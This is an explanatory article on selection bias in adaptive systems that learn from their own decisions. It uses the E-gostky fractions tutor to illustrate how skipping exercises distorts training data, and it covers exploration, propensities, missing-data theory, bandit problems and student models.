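# Selection bias in adaptive systems that train on their own choices, and exploration as a remedy

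## How a tutor that skips exercises produces its own training data

Selection bias is error that arises because the cases someone observes differ systematically from the population of interest. For example, a phone survey reaches only the people who pick up. Adaptive systems, meaning software that decides what each person sees or receives and updates itself on the results, can produce the same error themselves, because their earlier decisions determine which outcomes are available to train the next version of the model. A bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. A shopping site collects clicks only on the products it displayed. When a fraud filter blocks a payment, no one can find out whether the payment was honest. Similarly, police officers record more offences on the streets they patrol.

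A system's *policy* is the rule it uses to decide what to serve, skip, approve or block. A *withheld item* is an exercise, recommendation or decision outcome that the policy kept from a person, so nobody observed a response. Mistakes in withholding are harder to find than mistakes in serving. A bank's records show when a borrower defaults but not when a rejected applicant would have repaid, so a model trained on those records has no examples of the second mistake to learn from. The main remedy is *exploration*, which means serving some items that the policy would withhold so that the system can learn from the responses.

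The problem concerns choices that determine what a system observes. It is separate from the problems of models trained on text they generated.

A school tutoring system is a convenient main example because each decision is small, the rule fits on one line, and the designers noticed the selection bias and built in a countermeasure before any class used the system.

### The skipping rule

*E-gotsky* (Vainas, Bar-Ilan and colleagues, 2019) describes an engine for teaching fractions that a team largely from Microsoft tried out in the 2017–18 school year. The engine is based on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that children learn best in a "zone of proximal development", the range of tasks that a learner can do with help but cannot yet do alone. The team aimed to make each student's next exercise neither too easy nor too hard for them at that moment.

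E-gostky used a content provider's existing fourth-grade fractions course of 702 exercises, grouped into 120 learning units, 13 topics and four sections, with a quiz at the end of each section. Teaching experts had arranged the course in one fixed order meant for the average learner, which Vainas and colleagues call the baseline path. E-gostky only decided which upcoming exercises a student could skip. The provider gave the team no information about which topics build on which, so the engine estimated an exercise's difficulty mostly from the results of students who had already tried it.

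Each time a student finishes an exercise, the engine looks at the next five on the baseline path. For each one, it predicts the probability that the student will answer correctly at the first attempt and the time she will need to reach the correct answer. It makes these predictions with two random forests, which are models that combine the outputs of many decision trees, each grown on a different random sample of the data. The team kept 20 of 180 candidate features, ten for each forest, after finding that dropping the rest reduced accuracy only slightly.

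Twelve of those 20 inputs depend on which other students have answered which exercises. Nine of the twelve rank the student's speed against that of other students, and three describe the material: the average first-attempt success on the exercise, the same average for its whole learning unit, and the spread of the times that students took on the exercise. The other eight inputs depend only on the student's own record, such as her first-attempt success over the last one, three, five and twenty exercises of the same type.

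The skipping rule for an ordinary exercise $e$ and a student $s$ has two conditions, and both must hold:

$$\hat{p}(s,e) > a \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{t}(s,e) < b$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the predicted probability of success at the first attempt, $\hat{t}$ is the predicted time to success, and $a$ and $b$ are thresholds that the team chose. The engine keeps an exercise that the student would probably get right, but slowly. For bonus exercises, which are harder than normal, the engine instead skips any that the forests predict would be too hard, to spare struggling students. The student then receives the first of the five candidates that the engine has not skipped. If it skips all five, she receives the sixth without a check.

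The team chose the thresholds using records from the previous school year, when 714 students had worked through the same content with no adaptive engine. Because the records covered all the exercises, the team could identify which ones the rule would have skipped for each student and look up how that student had done on them. If the student had failed at the first attempt or had taken longer than average, the team counted a *false skip*, meaning an exercise the tutor skipped although the student would have struggled with it.

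In the replay, E-gostky's rule saved more time at any given rate of false skips than random skipping or a simple rule that skips after a fixed number of successes in a row. Vainas and colleagues then set the thresholds to save as much time as possible while keeping that rate below 10%. The savings were large for the top fifth of students, ranked by how often they answered correctly, while the bottom two fifths kept more of their practice. A tutor should behave this way, but it means that most of the answers missing after launch will be from stronger students.

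### What changes once the engine is running

The replay depended on students who had done every exercise, and a live engine no longer collects such complete records because it skips some exercises. When E-gostky skips an exercise, it gets no answer or solving time from that student, so nobody can tell from that exercise whether the skip was false. The team could measure the rate of false skips before launch, but cannot measure it again from the ordinary records collected afterward.

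Vainas and colleagues saw a related problem with the statistics on each exercise. The engine predicts from earlier students' results, but once every student uses it, the only students who attempt an exercise are those for whom the policy rated it suitable. In their words, "this set of students is no longer a good representation of the population."

When strong students skip an early exercise on recognising a half, the remaining answers come from students who find fractions difficult. The average success rate drops, and the exercise appears harder than it is for the class as a whole. Weaker students skip bonus exercises, so those come to appear easier than they are. In the trial, the engine recomputed its statistics every week and used the new averages in the following week's predictions. Those predictions determined who would skip each exercise, and therefore whose answers would enter the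 next averages. This cycle, in which a model's decisions determine the next model's training data, is a *feedback loop*.

E-gostky's choices affected its later predictions only through the forests' inputs. Vainas and colleagues describe weekly updates to the features and mention no refitting of the forests during the year. Changes in the inputs alone can cause errors, because the team had fitted the forests on data from a year in which "average success on this exercise" meant the average over all students. After launch, the same feature covered only the students whom the policy allowed to see the exercise. The average is still accurate for those students, but the forests use it as if it covered everyone. Refitting the forests on the new records would add a second way for the policy's choices to affect predictions, since the forests would then learn how features relate to success only from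 the pairs of student and exercise that the old policy had allowed.

Teachers may not notice what is missing from the data. "Fractions my way", a tutor for grades four and five from Israel's Center for Educational Technology and Microsoft, works much like E-gostky, in that strong students may skip basic practice and struggling students skip enrichment tasks. Berger-Baraban, Ayalon and Biton (2025) observed and interviewed five experienced teachers who used it for *Data-based instruction in mathematics among teachers using an adaptive learning environment*. The teachers' dashboard shows each student's result on each task as a coloured cell, from red for an error to dark green for a complete solution. Skipped tasks are grey, which can mean that the engine judged the task either needless repetition for that student or too difficult, and these are nearly opposite judgements about the child. One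 teacher, puzzled by two students whose rows ended in grey, had to open the tasks to work out which explanation was more likely. She decided that they were enrichment tasks and left them alone.

Another teacher in the same study noticed a girl who had done well on a run of activities and then did badly on some basic ones. The girl was confusing numerator and denominator. The teacher was surprised, and concluded that teachers should check understanding even in students who clearly seem to know the subject. She found the confusion because the tutor had assigned those activities and their cells were red. If the tutor had taken the earlier successes as proof of mastery and skipped them, the cells would have been grey and the teacher would have seen no errors. This is a single anecdote, but it illustrates how a false skip could stay hidden from a conscientious teacher.

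Experts also cannot always reconstruct why the engine skipped an exercise. In *Decisions of an adaptive engine from a didcatical perspective* (2023), researchers tried to restate the decisions of the "Fractions my way" engine as teaching decisions, such as going back to reinforce a topic or treating a misconception. They succeeded with most but not all. Even if they had explained every decision, a skip with a reasonable explanation could still have been wrong.

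### Two overrides and a correction

To address the unrepresentative data, Vainas and colleagues made the engine occasionally depart from its own rule. They took the idea from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards. Shani writes in *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited* that most empirical work in that field uses a fixed scheme that perturbs the program's decisions so that it sometimes tries less familiar actions. The usual scheme for choosing from a list of separate actions is "ε-greedy", in which the program acts at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action that looks best.

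E-gostky's version is simpler. When the rule calls for skipping an exercise, the engine serves it anyway with a probability of 10%. The probability of overriding a skip to collect data is the *exploration rate*, here ε = 0.1. If the engine draws independently for each exercise, a student with five easy exercises ahead of her would skip all five about 59% of the time (0.9⁵) and otherwise get at least one of them.

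The override sometimes makes the engine serve an exercise it would have skipped, but never makes it randomly skip one it would have served. This is sensible for a school, since students lose a little time at worst and never miss practice that the policy would have assigned. But it also means the engine collects no data on how students do without the exercises it keeps, so it can't directly test whether its threshold is too cautious and some of those exercises are unnecessary. How quickly students solve them could provide some indirect evidence.

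When the exploration rate is known, the system can record the probability that a given person is served a given item at the time of each decision. This probability is the item's *propensity*. An exercise that E-gostky's rule would serve has a propensity of 1 when its turn comes. One that the rule would skip has a propensity of 0.1, or 0 if exploration is switched off. The increase from 0 to 0.1 matters because, of every ten strong students for whom the rule would skip the exercise on halves, an average of one now does it. Since that student is chosen at random, her answer is evidence about the other nine, and an analyst who knows the propensity can weight her answer to represent all ten.

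Answers gathered in this way are called *counterfactual data* because they are the observed outcomes of choices that the policy would not normally have made. The exercises did take place, although in everyday use "counterfactual" describes something that never happened.

The second override lets the content provider flag an exercise as mandatory. A *mandatory item* goes to every user whatever the policy recommends, and in E-gostky users cannot skip it. Vainas and colleagues give grading as the reason for such items, since a teacher who grades students on an exercise needs all of them to have done it. A mandatory item has a propensity of 1 for every user, so its statistics keep covering the whole class. The provider chooses these exercises instead of leaving the choice to chance, as exploration does, and the data cover only the exercises chosen.

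A third mechanism helps the student more than it improves the data. If she fails her first attempt at an exercise that came right after a skip, the engine sends her back to the exercise she would have seen without the skip. This repairs some false skips within minutes, but it misses any gap that the next exercise doesn't test. It also adds answers to the records that are hard to interpret, because every student sent back has just made a mistake and will probably do worse on the exercise than the students who skipped it and carried on would have.

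Several students told the researchers that they had at first mistaken the skips for a software fault and had gone back on their own to do the questions they had missed. If those answers entered the weekly statistics, they came from students who had selected themselves, with a probability that nobody had set or could record.

### The trial of 2017–18

The classroom experiment began with 412 students in 18 classrooms in eight schools. The analysis excluded four schools, two because the computers malfunctioned and two because the teachers did not follow the guidelines or use the software for all the topics. That left 213 students in four schools. The exclusions had no obvious connection to how well E-gostky taught, but the results come only from schools where the equipment worked and the teachers cooperated, so they may not apply to schools where either is lacking.

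The researchers randomly assigned 30% of students to use the adaptive engine in all four sections of the course, 30% to use it in the first two sections and then move to the baseline path, and 40% to start on the baseline path and then move to the engine. They used this crossover design because the teaching experts had insisted that every student have the engine for at least half the course. Many classes never finished the later sections, and the limited data from those sections suggested strong carry-over effects from the earlier ones, so the main analysis compares the adaptive and baseline groups on the first two sections.

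Students with the engine finished those sections in 17% less time (p = .025). The conference version, *Staying in the zone* (Vainas, Ben-David and colleagues, 2019), repeats the figure and describes it as time saved in reaching comparable performance.

The school-by-school numbers are worth a look:

| School | Median time, adaptive (seconds) | Median time, baseline (seconds) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
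| 1 | 9,121 | 10,973 | .091 |
| 2 | 8,536 | 11,666 | .006 |
| 3 | 7,285 | 9,423 | .224 |
| 4 | 8,039 | 9,749 | .214 |

The adaptive group was faster in all four schools, by 17% to 27% at the median, but only School 2's result was significant on its own. The researchers tested each school separately and then applied a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies a p-value by the number of tests because more tests give more chances of a fluke. The overall p-value of .025 is, up to rounding, four times School 2's .006. It is therefore good evidence that the engine saved time in at least one school, but weaker evidence for the size of the saving across all four. Stronger evidence was unlikely with groups as small as School 3's ten baseline students.

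A tutor that removes exercises should save time, but the results are mixed on whether students learned as much. On the first quiz, the baseline group scored higher, at the edge of significance (p = .049). The difference came mainly from School 4, where the median was 10 out of 13 for the baseline group and 9 for the adaptive group. On the second quiz, the same kind of test showed no significant difference (p = .386). When the team compared the groups question by question, the baseline group did better on both quizzes (p = .008 and p = .002). With School 4 left out, the difference was significant only on the second quiz (p = .008). However, the adaptive group improved more from the first quiz to the second, though this difference was not quite significant (p = .06).

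Vainas and colleagues conclude that any difference in scores is small, and suggest that the randomisation may have produced unbalanced groups or that the engine should skip somewhat less. Both are possible. The simplest interpretation of the quiz results is that the engine saved time but may have slightly reduced learning, as one would expect if some of the skips were false. The trial cannot settle whether they were, because nobody saw how the students would have done on the exercises they skipped.

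The engine also changed how students behaved. The software told them how many exercises they had skipped, and they took this as praise. They nicknamed E-gostky "the skipping engine", and some reported thinking longer before they answered in order to earn more skips. The adaptive group guessed 25% less often than the baseline group, judging by how many answers came implausibly fast. Vainas and colleagues admit that they cannot separate the effect of better-chosen exercises from the effect of this notification. The 714 students whose records had shaped the forests were therefore working under different incentives from the students whose answers the forests now had to predict. Exploration can restore the missing students to the averages, but it cannot remove this difference in incentives.

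The trial did not test how much the 10% rule contributed to these results. The forests and thresholds came from a year without skipping, so their initial data was complete. During the trial, 40% of the students were on the baseline path in the first two sections, and the plan kept 30% there in the last two. These students, strong and weak alike, still got every exercise, so the situation the team had warned about, with every student on the engine, did not arise. Vainas and colleagues do not specify whether the weekly statistics included the baseline students' answers. If they did, this control group partly protected the averages. A school that adopted the tutor for everyone would not have such a group.

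A direct test would have needed another group of students with exploration switched off, and statistics computed separately for each group, to show whether the averages diverged and whether false skips became more common. Vainas and colleagues report no such comparison. Their 17% figure therefore applies to the engine with exploration running, and it already includes the time students spent on explored exercises.

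They also don't describe weighting the explored answers or recording the propensities needed to do so later. If the weekly averages pooled every answer equally, a strong student who happened to get the exercise on halves counted only as much as a struggling student who was certain to get it, even though she represented about nine other strong students who had skipped it.

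## How skipping distorts what the system learns

When a tutor gives every recorded answer equal weight, the answers it never collected can distort what it learns in three ways. They bias the averages it uses as inputs. They leave some kinds of student out of the records, so the model has to extrapolate to them from other students. And if something outside the records influenced who answered, the collected answers may be a poor guide to how other students would have answered, even those with the same recorded characteristics.

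### Biased averages

Suppose 100 students could attempt an exercise. Sixty are strong and would each succeed at the first attempt with probability 0.95. Forty are weak and would succeed with probability 0.50. If everyone does the exercise, the expected success rate is

$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.50 = 0.77$$

If the policy skips the exercise for all the strong students, only the forty weak students answer it. The recorded average is then 0.50, even though the exercise is as hard as before.

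The size of the error follows a simple formula. Write $\pi$ for a student's propensity and $\mu$ for her probability of success. With many students, the recorded average approaches $E[\pi\mu]/E[\pi]$, so

$$\text{recorded average} - \text{true average} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\pi,\mu)}{E[\pi]}$$

In the example, the covariance is −0.108 and the average propensity is 0.40, so the error is −0.27. Class size does not appear in the formula, so 100,000 students would produce the same error as 100. If the policy served a random half of the class, the covariance would be zero and the recorded average would be right, apart from chance. For a bonus exercise that the policy skips for the forty weak students, the error is positive, and the recorded average of 0.95 is 0.18 too high.

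A different bias arises even when all the students are alike. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, studied learners who collect more observations of an option after a promising start. In one example, the true average payoff is zero and the standard deviation is 1. The learner takes two observations, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The expected final average is −0.141, because ten new observations dilute a lucky start more than one new observation dilutes an unlucky start.

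A tutor does the reverse, skipping an exercise more often after good early results and so collecting fewer further answers to it. Denrell proves that an average collected this way is too high in expectation, and swapping the ten and the one in his example gives +0.141. A lucky first group of students can therefore make an exercise look easier than it is, while the loss of strong students makes it look harder. Denrell's bias fades as observations accumulate, but the error from losing strong students does not, so that error should dominate for an exercise that many students have answered. But his theorem assumes that at least one more observation always arrives. If the policy completely stops giving an exercise to some kind of student, no further answers arrive to reduce an early error about those students.

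### Empty regions

*Support* is the condition that every kind of case of interest has a propensity above zero. A fixed threshold without exploration violates it for every student whose prediction clears the threshold. In the example, the records contain no strong student's answer to the exercise, so the model must extrapolate from weak students' answers. A random forest averages the outcomes of the training cases that fall in the same branch, so it predicts that a strong student will do about as well as the best students who did the exercise. A logistic regression extends its fitted curve instead, and neither prediction can be checked against the records.

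*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses a constructed lending example to show how wrong the guess can be. Every applicant would repay. Ninety percent have the feature value $x=-1$ and ten percent have $x=1$. The lender estimates the probability of repayment as $\sigma(\theta x)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and the single parameter $\theta$ lies between 0 and some maximum $B$. It lends whenever $\theta x$ is at least zero. Raising $\theta$ improves the prediction for applicants with $x=1$ and worsens it for those with $x=-1$.

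With everyone's outcomes available, the best fit is $\theta=0$, and the lender lends to everybody. But if it starts with any positive $\theta$, it lends only to the ten percent, all of whom repay, and retraining on those repayments pushes $\theta$ up to $B$. The lender is then as pessimistic about the other ninety percent as the model allows, although none of them would have defaulted. Valdrighi and colleagues conclude that retraining on accepted cases can end arbitrarily far from the right model, even when applicants do not change their behaviour in response.

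The example is contrived, since a model with a separate constant term would not have to trade one group off against the other. But a more flexible model would still have no data on the ninety percent, so its predictions for them would depend on its default settings.

Without outside knowledge, an unseen probability could be anything from 0 to 1. In the class of 100, the forty recorded answers average 0.50 and the other sixty could average anything, so the true success rate lies between 0.20 and 0.80. If teachers assume that strong students do at least as well as weak ones, the range narrows to 0.50 to 0.80. Valdrighi and colleagues use limits like these in training, taking the worst case within them for each rejected applicant. They prove a bound on the resulting error that shrinks as the limits tighten and as the lender observes more outcomes. In their lending experiments, the method came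 close to retraining with complete data.

### Selection on something the records leave out

Now suppose the policy skips the exercise for all sixty strong students, but their teacher notices six who look unsure and sends them back to do it. Three of the six succeed. The other 54 would all have succeeded, so the true rate for the sixty is still 0.95, but the records show a success rate of 0.50 from six answers. Even an analyst who looks at strong students separately will conclude that they find the exercise as hard as the weak ones do. The error arises because the teacher chose students who looked unsure, which predicts how they will do, and the software doesn't record how students look.

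Doctors create the same problem when they decide whom to test. Researchers in diagnostic medicine have long called the resulting error "verification bias". *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting acute coronary syndrome from heart tracings, links it to what machine-learning researchers call "selective labels", outcomes that are available only where an earlier decision allowed them. Judges' decisions raise a similar problem, because judges may see things in court that no database records. For such decisions, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible values for certain measures of error. To get a single value, it has to assume that selection depends only on recorded information and that the probability of selection is never too close to 0 or 1.

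An automated tutor has an advantage over a doctor or judge here, because its policy can act only on inputs that the software holds. The advantage lasts only as long as someone keeps those inputs. E-gostky's exercise averages changed every week, so an analyst with only the latest values could not work out why the engine skipped an exercise in November. Teachers also assign extra work outside the policy, and some students in E-gostky's trial went back to skipped exercises on their own.

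### When the missing answers do no harm

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that caused data to go missing. In the simplest case, the data are *missing completely at random*, meaning that every case has the same probability of being missing (*Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*), so a plain average of the observed cases is unbiased.

Rubin's weaker condition is *missing at random*. Despite the name, it allows the probability that an answer is missing to depend on anything in the records. Once the analyst takes those records into account, though, that probability must not depend on the missing answer itself:

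$$P(R \mid Y_{\text{obs}}, Y_{\text{mis}}, X) = P(R \mid Y_{\text{obs}}, X)$$

Here $R$ is the pattern of which answers arrived, $Y_{\text{obs}}$ and $Y_{\text{mis}}$ are the observed and missing answers, and $X$ is everything else on record. Rubin adds that the settings of the missing-data process must be "distinct" from the quantities of interest. For a tutor, this roughly means that an analyst who knew the skipping thresholds would learn nothing extra about how hard the exercises are. When both conditions hold, a likelihood or Bayesian analysis can leave out the skipping rule, and the missing answers are *ignorable*. The missing answers are non-ignorable when the teacher sends back puzzled students.

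Adaptive tests are the closest parallel to a tutor. The computer chooses each question based on the examinee's earlier answers, so most examinees never see most of the questions. *Missing Responses and IRT Ability Estimation* (Mislevy and Wu, 1996) applies Rubin's conditions to this and other reasons for missing responses. The unasked questions of an adaptive test are ignorable if the analysis includes the answers that determined the choice. A question that an examinee leaves blank because she cannot do it is not ignorable, because whether the answer is missing depends on what it would have been. An earlier report, *Inferring Examinee Ability When Some Item Responses Are Missing*, covers estimates of both the questions and the examinees, which a tutor needs.

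Such analyses use item response theory, a family of models that separates the ability of the person from the difficulty of the question. In its simplest form,

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the student's ability and $b$ is the difficulty of the exercise. Suppose that other exercises, which both groups did, put the strong students' ability at 2.94 and the weak students' at 0. The forty weak students succeed half the time on the new exercise, so its difficulty must be 0. Putting 2.94 into the formula gives a success rate of 0.95 for the strong students, and the class average comes back to 0.77 without a single strong student having done the exercise.

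However, the missing 0.95 came from the assumed shape of the curve. Under Rubin's conditions, an analyst does not have to model why the answers are missing, but she still does not know what they would have been. If the exercise has a trap for students who work fast, strong students might do much worse than the curve implies, even though the weak students' answers would still fit it perfectly.

E-gostky's average for each exercise is a plain mean over the students who answered it. That is safe only if the answers are missing completely at random, and a policy that skips exercises for strong students violates that condition. The forests receive some information about ability from the student's own recent results. But those results describe the student whose success the forest is predicting, not the students whose answers went into the average, so a forest fitted on the old, complete records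 cannot adjust for who answered. A difficulty estimate that accounted for this would avoid the problem. If the school also used outside information to assign exercises, such as last year's marks, the estimate would need to include that too.

### Errors that correct themselves

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts feedback loops by the part of the system that the decision changes. In a "feature" loop, the decision changes the inputs, as happens with E-gostky's weekly averages. In an "ML model" loop, the decision determines which cases enter the retraining data, as would happen if a school refitted the forests on the tutor's own records. Pagan and colleagues find that loops can perpetuate, strengthen or reduce a bias.

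The bias in the 0.50 average limits itself. Suppose the tutor skips an exercise when predicted success exceeds 0.80, and predicts that a strong student will beat the exercise's average by 0.18, as strong students did when everyone took it. All 100 students in the first class do the exercise. Their average is 0.77, so the prediction for strong students is 0.95, and the strong students in the second class skip it. If the average covers only the latest class, it drops to 0.50 and the prediction for strong students drops to 0.68. That is below 0.80, so the whole third class does the exercise, the average returns to 0.77, and the cycle repeats.

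If the tutor instead keeps a running average over all classes, the drop is slower. With the same numbers, the average falls to 0.69 after the second class, 0.65 after the third, 0.62 after the fourth and 0.60 after the fifth, so everyone in the sixth class does the exercise. From then on the average hovers around 0.62, the value at which the prediction for strong students equals the threshold. It never returns to 0.77, but it doesn't settle at 0.50. Some strong students spend a few minutes on an exercise they don't need, and their answers stop the error from growing.

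Bonus exercises work in a similar way. When only strong students attempt one, it looks easy, so the tutor starts giving it to weaker students, and their failures bring the average down. This does more harm here because the policy skips bonus exercises to avoid discouraging weaker students.

### Errors that persist

Now consider the sixty strong students more closely. Suppose that the model rates them all the same, but only fifty of them would succeed with probability 0.95. The other ten have a misunderstanding that their earlier exercises did not test, and would succeed with probability 0.40. The pooled success rate is

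$$\frac{50 \times 0.95 + 10 \times 0.40}{60} \approx 0.86$$

The model's estimate of 0.86 is above the threshold of 0.80, so the tutor skips the exercise for all sixty students. On average, 8.5 of them would have failed at the first attempt, including six of the ten misjudged students. Because the students never attempt the exercise, the records contain none of these failures. The estimate is correct for the group as a whole, so a team that checked it against complete records from an earlier year would find nothing wrong.

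Refitting the model does not help, because the new data contain no answers from these students to this exercise. The tutor may still identify the ten indirectly. They may do badly on a later exercise, which lowers their predicted success, or fail the one right after the skip, in which case E-gostky sends them back. Neither will happen if the misunderstanding affects only exercises that the tutor keeps skipping.

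A crude model may do better here than a good one. If the recorded average falls because strong students are missing from it, the prediction for all sixty may drop below 0.80, and the tutor will serve them the exercise, giving the ten the practice they need. Correcting the average would remove this accidental benefit. The students' answers would improve later predictions only if some recorded feature separated the ten from the fifty. In E-gostky's case, that feature might be one of the 160 that the team dropped.

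So whether an error lasts depends largely on which decision it leads to:

| Decision | Student would have succeeded quickly | Student would have struggled |
|---|---|---|
| Serve | Needless practice, recorded | Useful practice, recorded |
| Skip | Time saved, no answer recorded | False skip, no answer recorded |

If the model underestimates a student, the tutor gives her the exercise and her answer shows the mistake. But if the model overestimates her enough that the tutor skips the exercise, there is no answer to correct the estimate. Psychologists and management researchers call this general pattern the "hot stove effect", after the cat that touches a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too. In the situations they usually study, people avoid what they think is bad, so they don't correct their pessimism. A tutor skips exercises it predicts the student can do, so its uncorrected errors are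 optimistic.

For the same reason, nobody can compute a live tutor's false-skip rate from its own logs. The logs record how many exercises the tutor skipped, but not how many of those skips were false. After sixty skips, anywhere from zero to sixty could be false.

Filling in the missing outcomes with the model's own predictions is a poor way to audit a skipping rule. The tutor skips an exercise only when predicted success is above 0.80, so the imputed failure rate is below 20% whatever the students would have done. Even if all sixty strong students would have failed, the imputed rate would be 14%. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) considers this kind of imputation for decisions about people, after pointing out that a fairness measure calculated from accepted people misses any disparity among the rejected.

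Results on the exercises that students do receive are not a much better guide. In E-gostky's trial, the adaptive group succeeded at the first attempt less often than the baseline group on practice exercises (p = .010). Vainas and colleagues took this as a sign that the engine was working, since it had removed the easy exercises. That reading is reasonable, but the rate would also fall if false skips had left students less prepared for later exercises, and the rate alone is not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

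### A learner who stops looking

In economics, Rothschild (1974) studied a similar problem in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, where a shop does not know how many customers will buy at each price. The shop faces a *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which it repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and sees only the result of the one it picks.

A "greedy" learner, which always takes the option that looks best so far, can get stuck on a worse one. Suppose one arm succeeds with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.6, and the learner tries each once. There is a 12% chance (0.2 × 0.6) that the better arm fails and the worse one succeeds. The learner then never returns to the better arm, because that arm's average stays at zero while the worse arm's average, with at least one success, is always above zero. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes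 a positive probability of failure as typical for the greedy strategy when trying one arm gives no information about the others.

Rothschild's result is more surprising because his shop is not greedy. It follows the best possible plan, including any experiments that are worth their cost. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, summarise the result as showing that even this seller cannot be certain of eventually learning the true demand. Tehrani, Zhai and Zhao (2012), in *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty*, explain that the optimal policy tries the other arms a finite number of times and then settles on one, which may not be the best.

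The reason is that the seller values money today more than money later, so at some point another experiment costs more than it is expected to return. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) points out that the result does not hold without this discounting. For a school, some false skips may likewise be worth tolerating. But a skipping rule without exploration stops collecting answers as soon as the prediction crosses a threshold, regardless of what another answer would be worth.

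Harrison and colleagues also show how learning can stop while the seller is still uncertain. In one of their examples, the seller does not know whether the probability of a sale at price $p$ is $1.4-0.9p$ or $0.8-0.3p$. The two lines cross at a price of 1, where both give a 50% chance of a sale. A seller who gives the second line a probability of two-thirds, and who wants only to maximise revenue from the next customer, will charge exactly 1. Each sale or refusal is then equally likely under both lines, so the seller's belief never changes. But 1 is not the best price under either line, so the seller indefinitely loses about 8% of the achievable revenue if the first is true, or 6% if the second is. Harrison and colleagues prevent this by keeping prices away from the crossing point.

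Every skip is uninformative in the same way as charging that price, because the system records the same thing whether the ten misjudged students would succeed with probability 0.95 or 0.40.

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out when a greedy learner gets stuck on an inferior option in settings where results on one option carry information about others. It can happen when there is a "decoy", a false theory that recommends an inferior option but correctly predicts that option's average reward. A learner that adopts the theory keeps choosing the option, and the results keep confirming the theory. If a decoy exists, the greedy learner has some chance, possibly very small, of staying with it forever. If none exists, the total loss grows only with the logarithm of time.

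However, they also found that the greedy strategy can succeed when the learner faces a sufficiently varied stream of people and the payoffs follow a simple linear formula, because different people lead the learner to try different options without deliberate exploration. A mixed class does this for a tutor to some extent: weak students answer the exercises that strong students skip, and item response theory can apply the information from those answers to the strong students. But when Slivkins and colleagues replaced the linear formula with the weaker assumption that similar people get similar results from similar options, the greedy strategy failed in almost all cases. The variety of the class also doesn't help the ten students whose misunderstanding no recorded feature reveals.

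## What data from adaptive tutors show

An ordinary tutor's records don't include answers to questions it didn't ask, so researchers study the resulting distortion by simulating students whose knowledge they set themselves, or by giving some real students questions chosen at random. Pelánek, Řihák and Papoušek (2016) did both in *Impact of Data Collection on Interpretation and Evaluation of Student Models*. They were the first to study systematically how a tutor's choices affect its *student model*, which estimates what a student knows and predicts her answers, though others had noticed parts of the problem.

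### Two models of a student

Bayesian knowledge tracing treats a skill as something a student either knows or doesn't. It has four parameters: the probability that she knows the skill at the start, the probability that she learns it at each step, the probability of a slip (a wrong answer although she knows the skill) and the probability of a lucky guess. If $L$ is the current probability that she knows the skill, then

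$$P(\text{correct}) = L(1-P_{\text{slip}}) + (1-L)P_{\text{guess}}$$

After each answer, the model uses Bayes' rule to update $L$, the probability that the student knows the skill, then adds the chance that she has just learned it. A tutor might end practice when $L$ reaches 0.95.

The Elo system, which comes from chess, uses the item response formula with ability $\theta$ and difficulty $b$, also known as the Rasch model. Instead of fitting everything at once, it adjusts both ratings after every answer:

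$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + K(X-P), \qquad b \leftarrow b - K(X-P)$$

Here $X$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $P$ is the predicted probability of success, and $K$ sets the size of the step. With $K=0.3$, if a student's predicted probability was 0.75, their skill estimate rises by 0.075 after a correct answer and falls by 0.225 after a wrong one. The exercise's difficulty estimate moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

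### Stopping after three correct answers

Many tutors let a student move on once she has mastered a topic, for example after three correct answers in a row. Strong students leave early, so the later attempts come mostly from weaker ones. Pelánek and colleagues call this "mastery attrition bias".

Selection bias also affects learning curves, which plot the error rate against the number of attempts. In one simulation, every student improved steadily with practice. When every student did all the exercises, the curve fell as expected. Under the three-in-a-row rule, it became much flatter and noisier because the most skilled students kept dropping out of the average. A researcher reading that curve would underestimate how much the students had learned.

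If students decide when to stop, the error can go the other way. Suppose half the users of a voluntary site succeed 50% of the time and the other half 80%, and nobody learns anything. The average success rate starts at 65%. If the weaker users give up sooner, the average climbs toward 80%, and the site appears to be teaching its users.

The stopping rule also changed the parameters of a fitted model, even though the model had the correct form. Pelánek and colleagues generated answers with Bayesian knowledge tracing and then fitted the same kind of model to them.

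| Parameter | True value | Fitted, 20 answers per student | Fitted, three-in-a-row rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the skill at the start | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Learns it at each step | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Slip | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| Guess | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

If the values in the last column were correct, most students would arrive knowing the skill and still get more than half of the exercises wrong. A tutor that used these distorted values with the 0.95 threshold would cause false skips, because it would release a student whose first two answers were correct. Under the true values, the probability that she knows the skill at that point is only 0.79, and she would need four correct answers to reach the threshold.

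The size of the shift is puzzling, though, because the rule depends only on recorded answers. The missing answers are therefore ignorable in Rubin's sense, and a maximum-likelihood fit to enough data should be close to the true parameters. The rule also keeps every student's first three answers. Under the true parameters, 21% of students get all three right, but under the fitted ones only 8% would. The fitted model is wrong even about the complete part of the data, so the fitting procedure is probably part of the cause. Pelánek and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy or give the number of simulated students. The example is a good reason to distrust parameters fitted to a mastery tutor's logs, but it is weaker evidence that the missing answers alone caused the shift.

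Two of their other examples concern the choice between models. One compares knowledge tracing with performance factor analysis, a logistic regression on the student's past successes and failures. The simulated students learned in the same way throughout, but performance factor analysis predicted better when they all did the same number of exercises, and knowledge tracing predicted better when they stopped at mastery.

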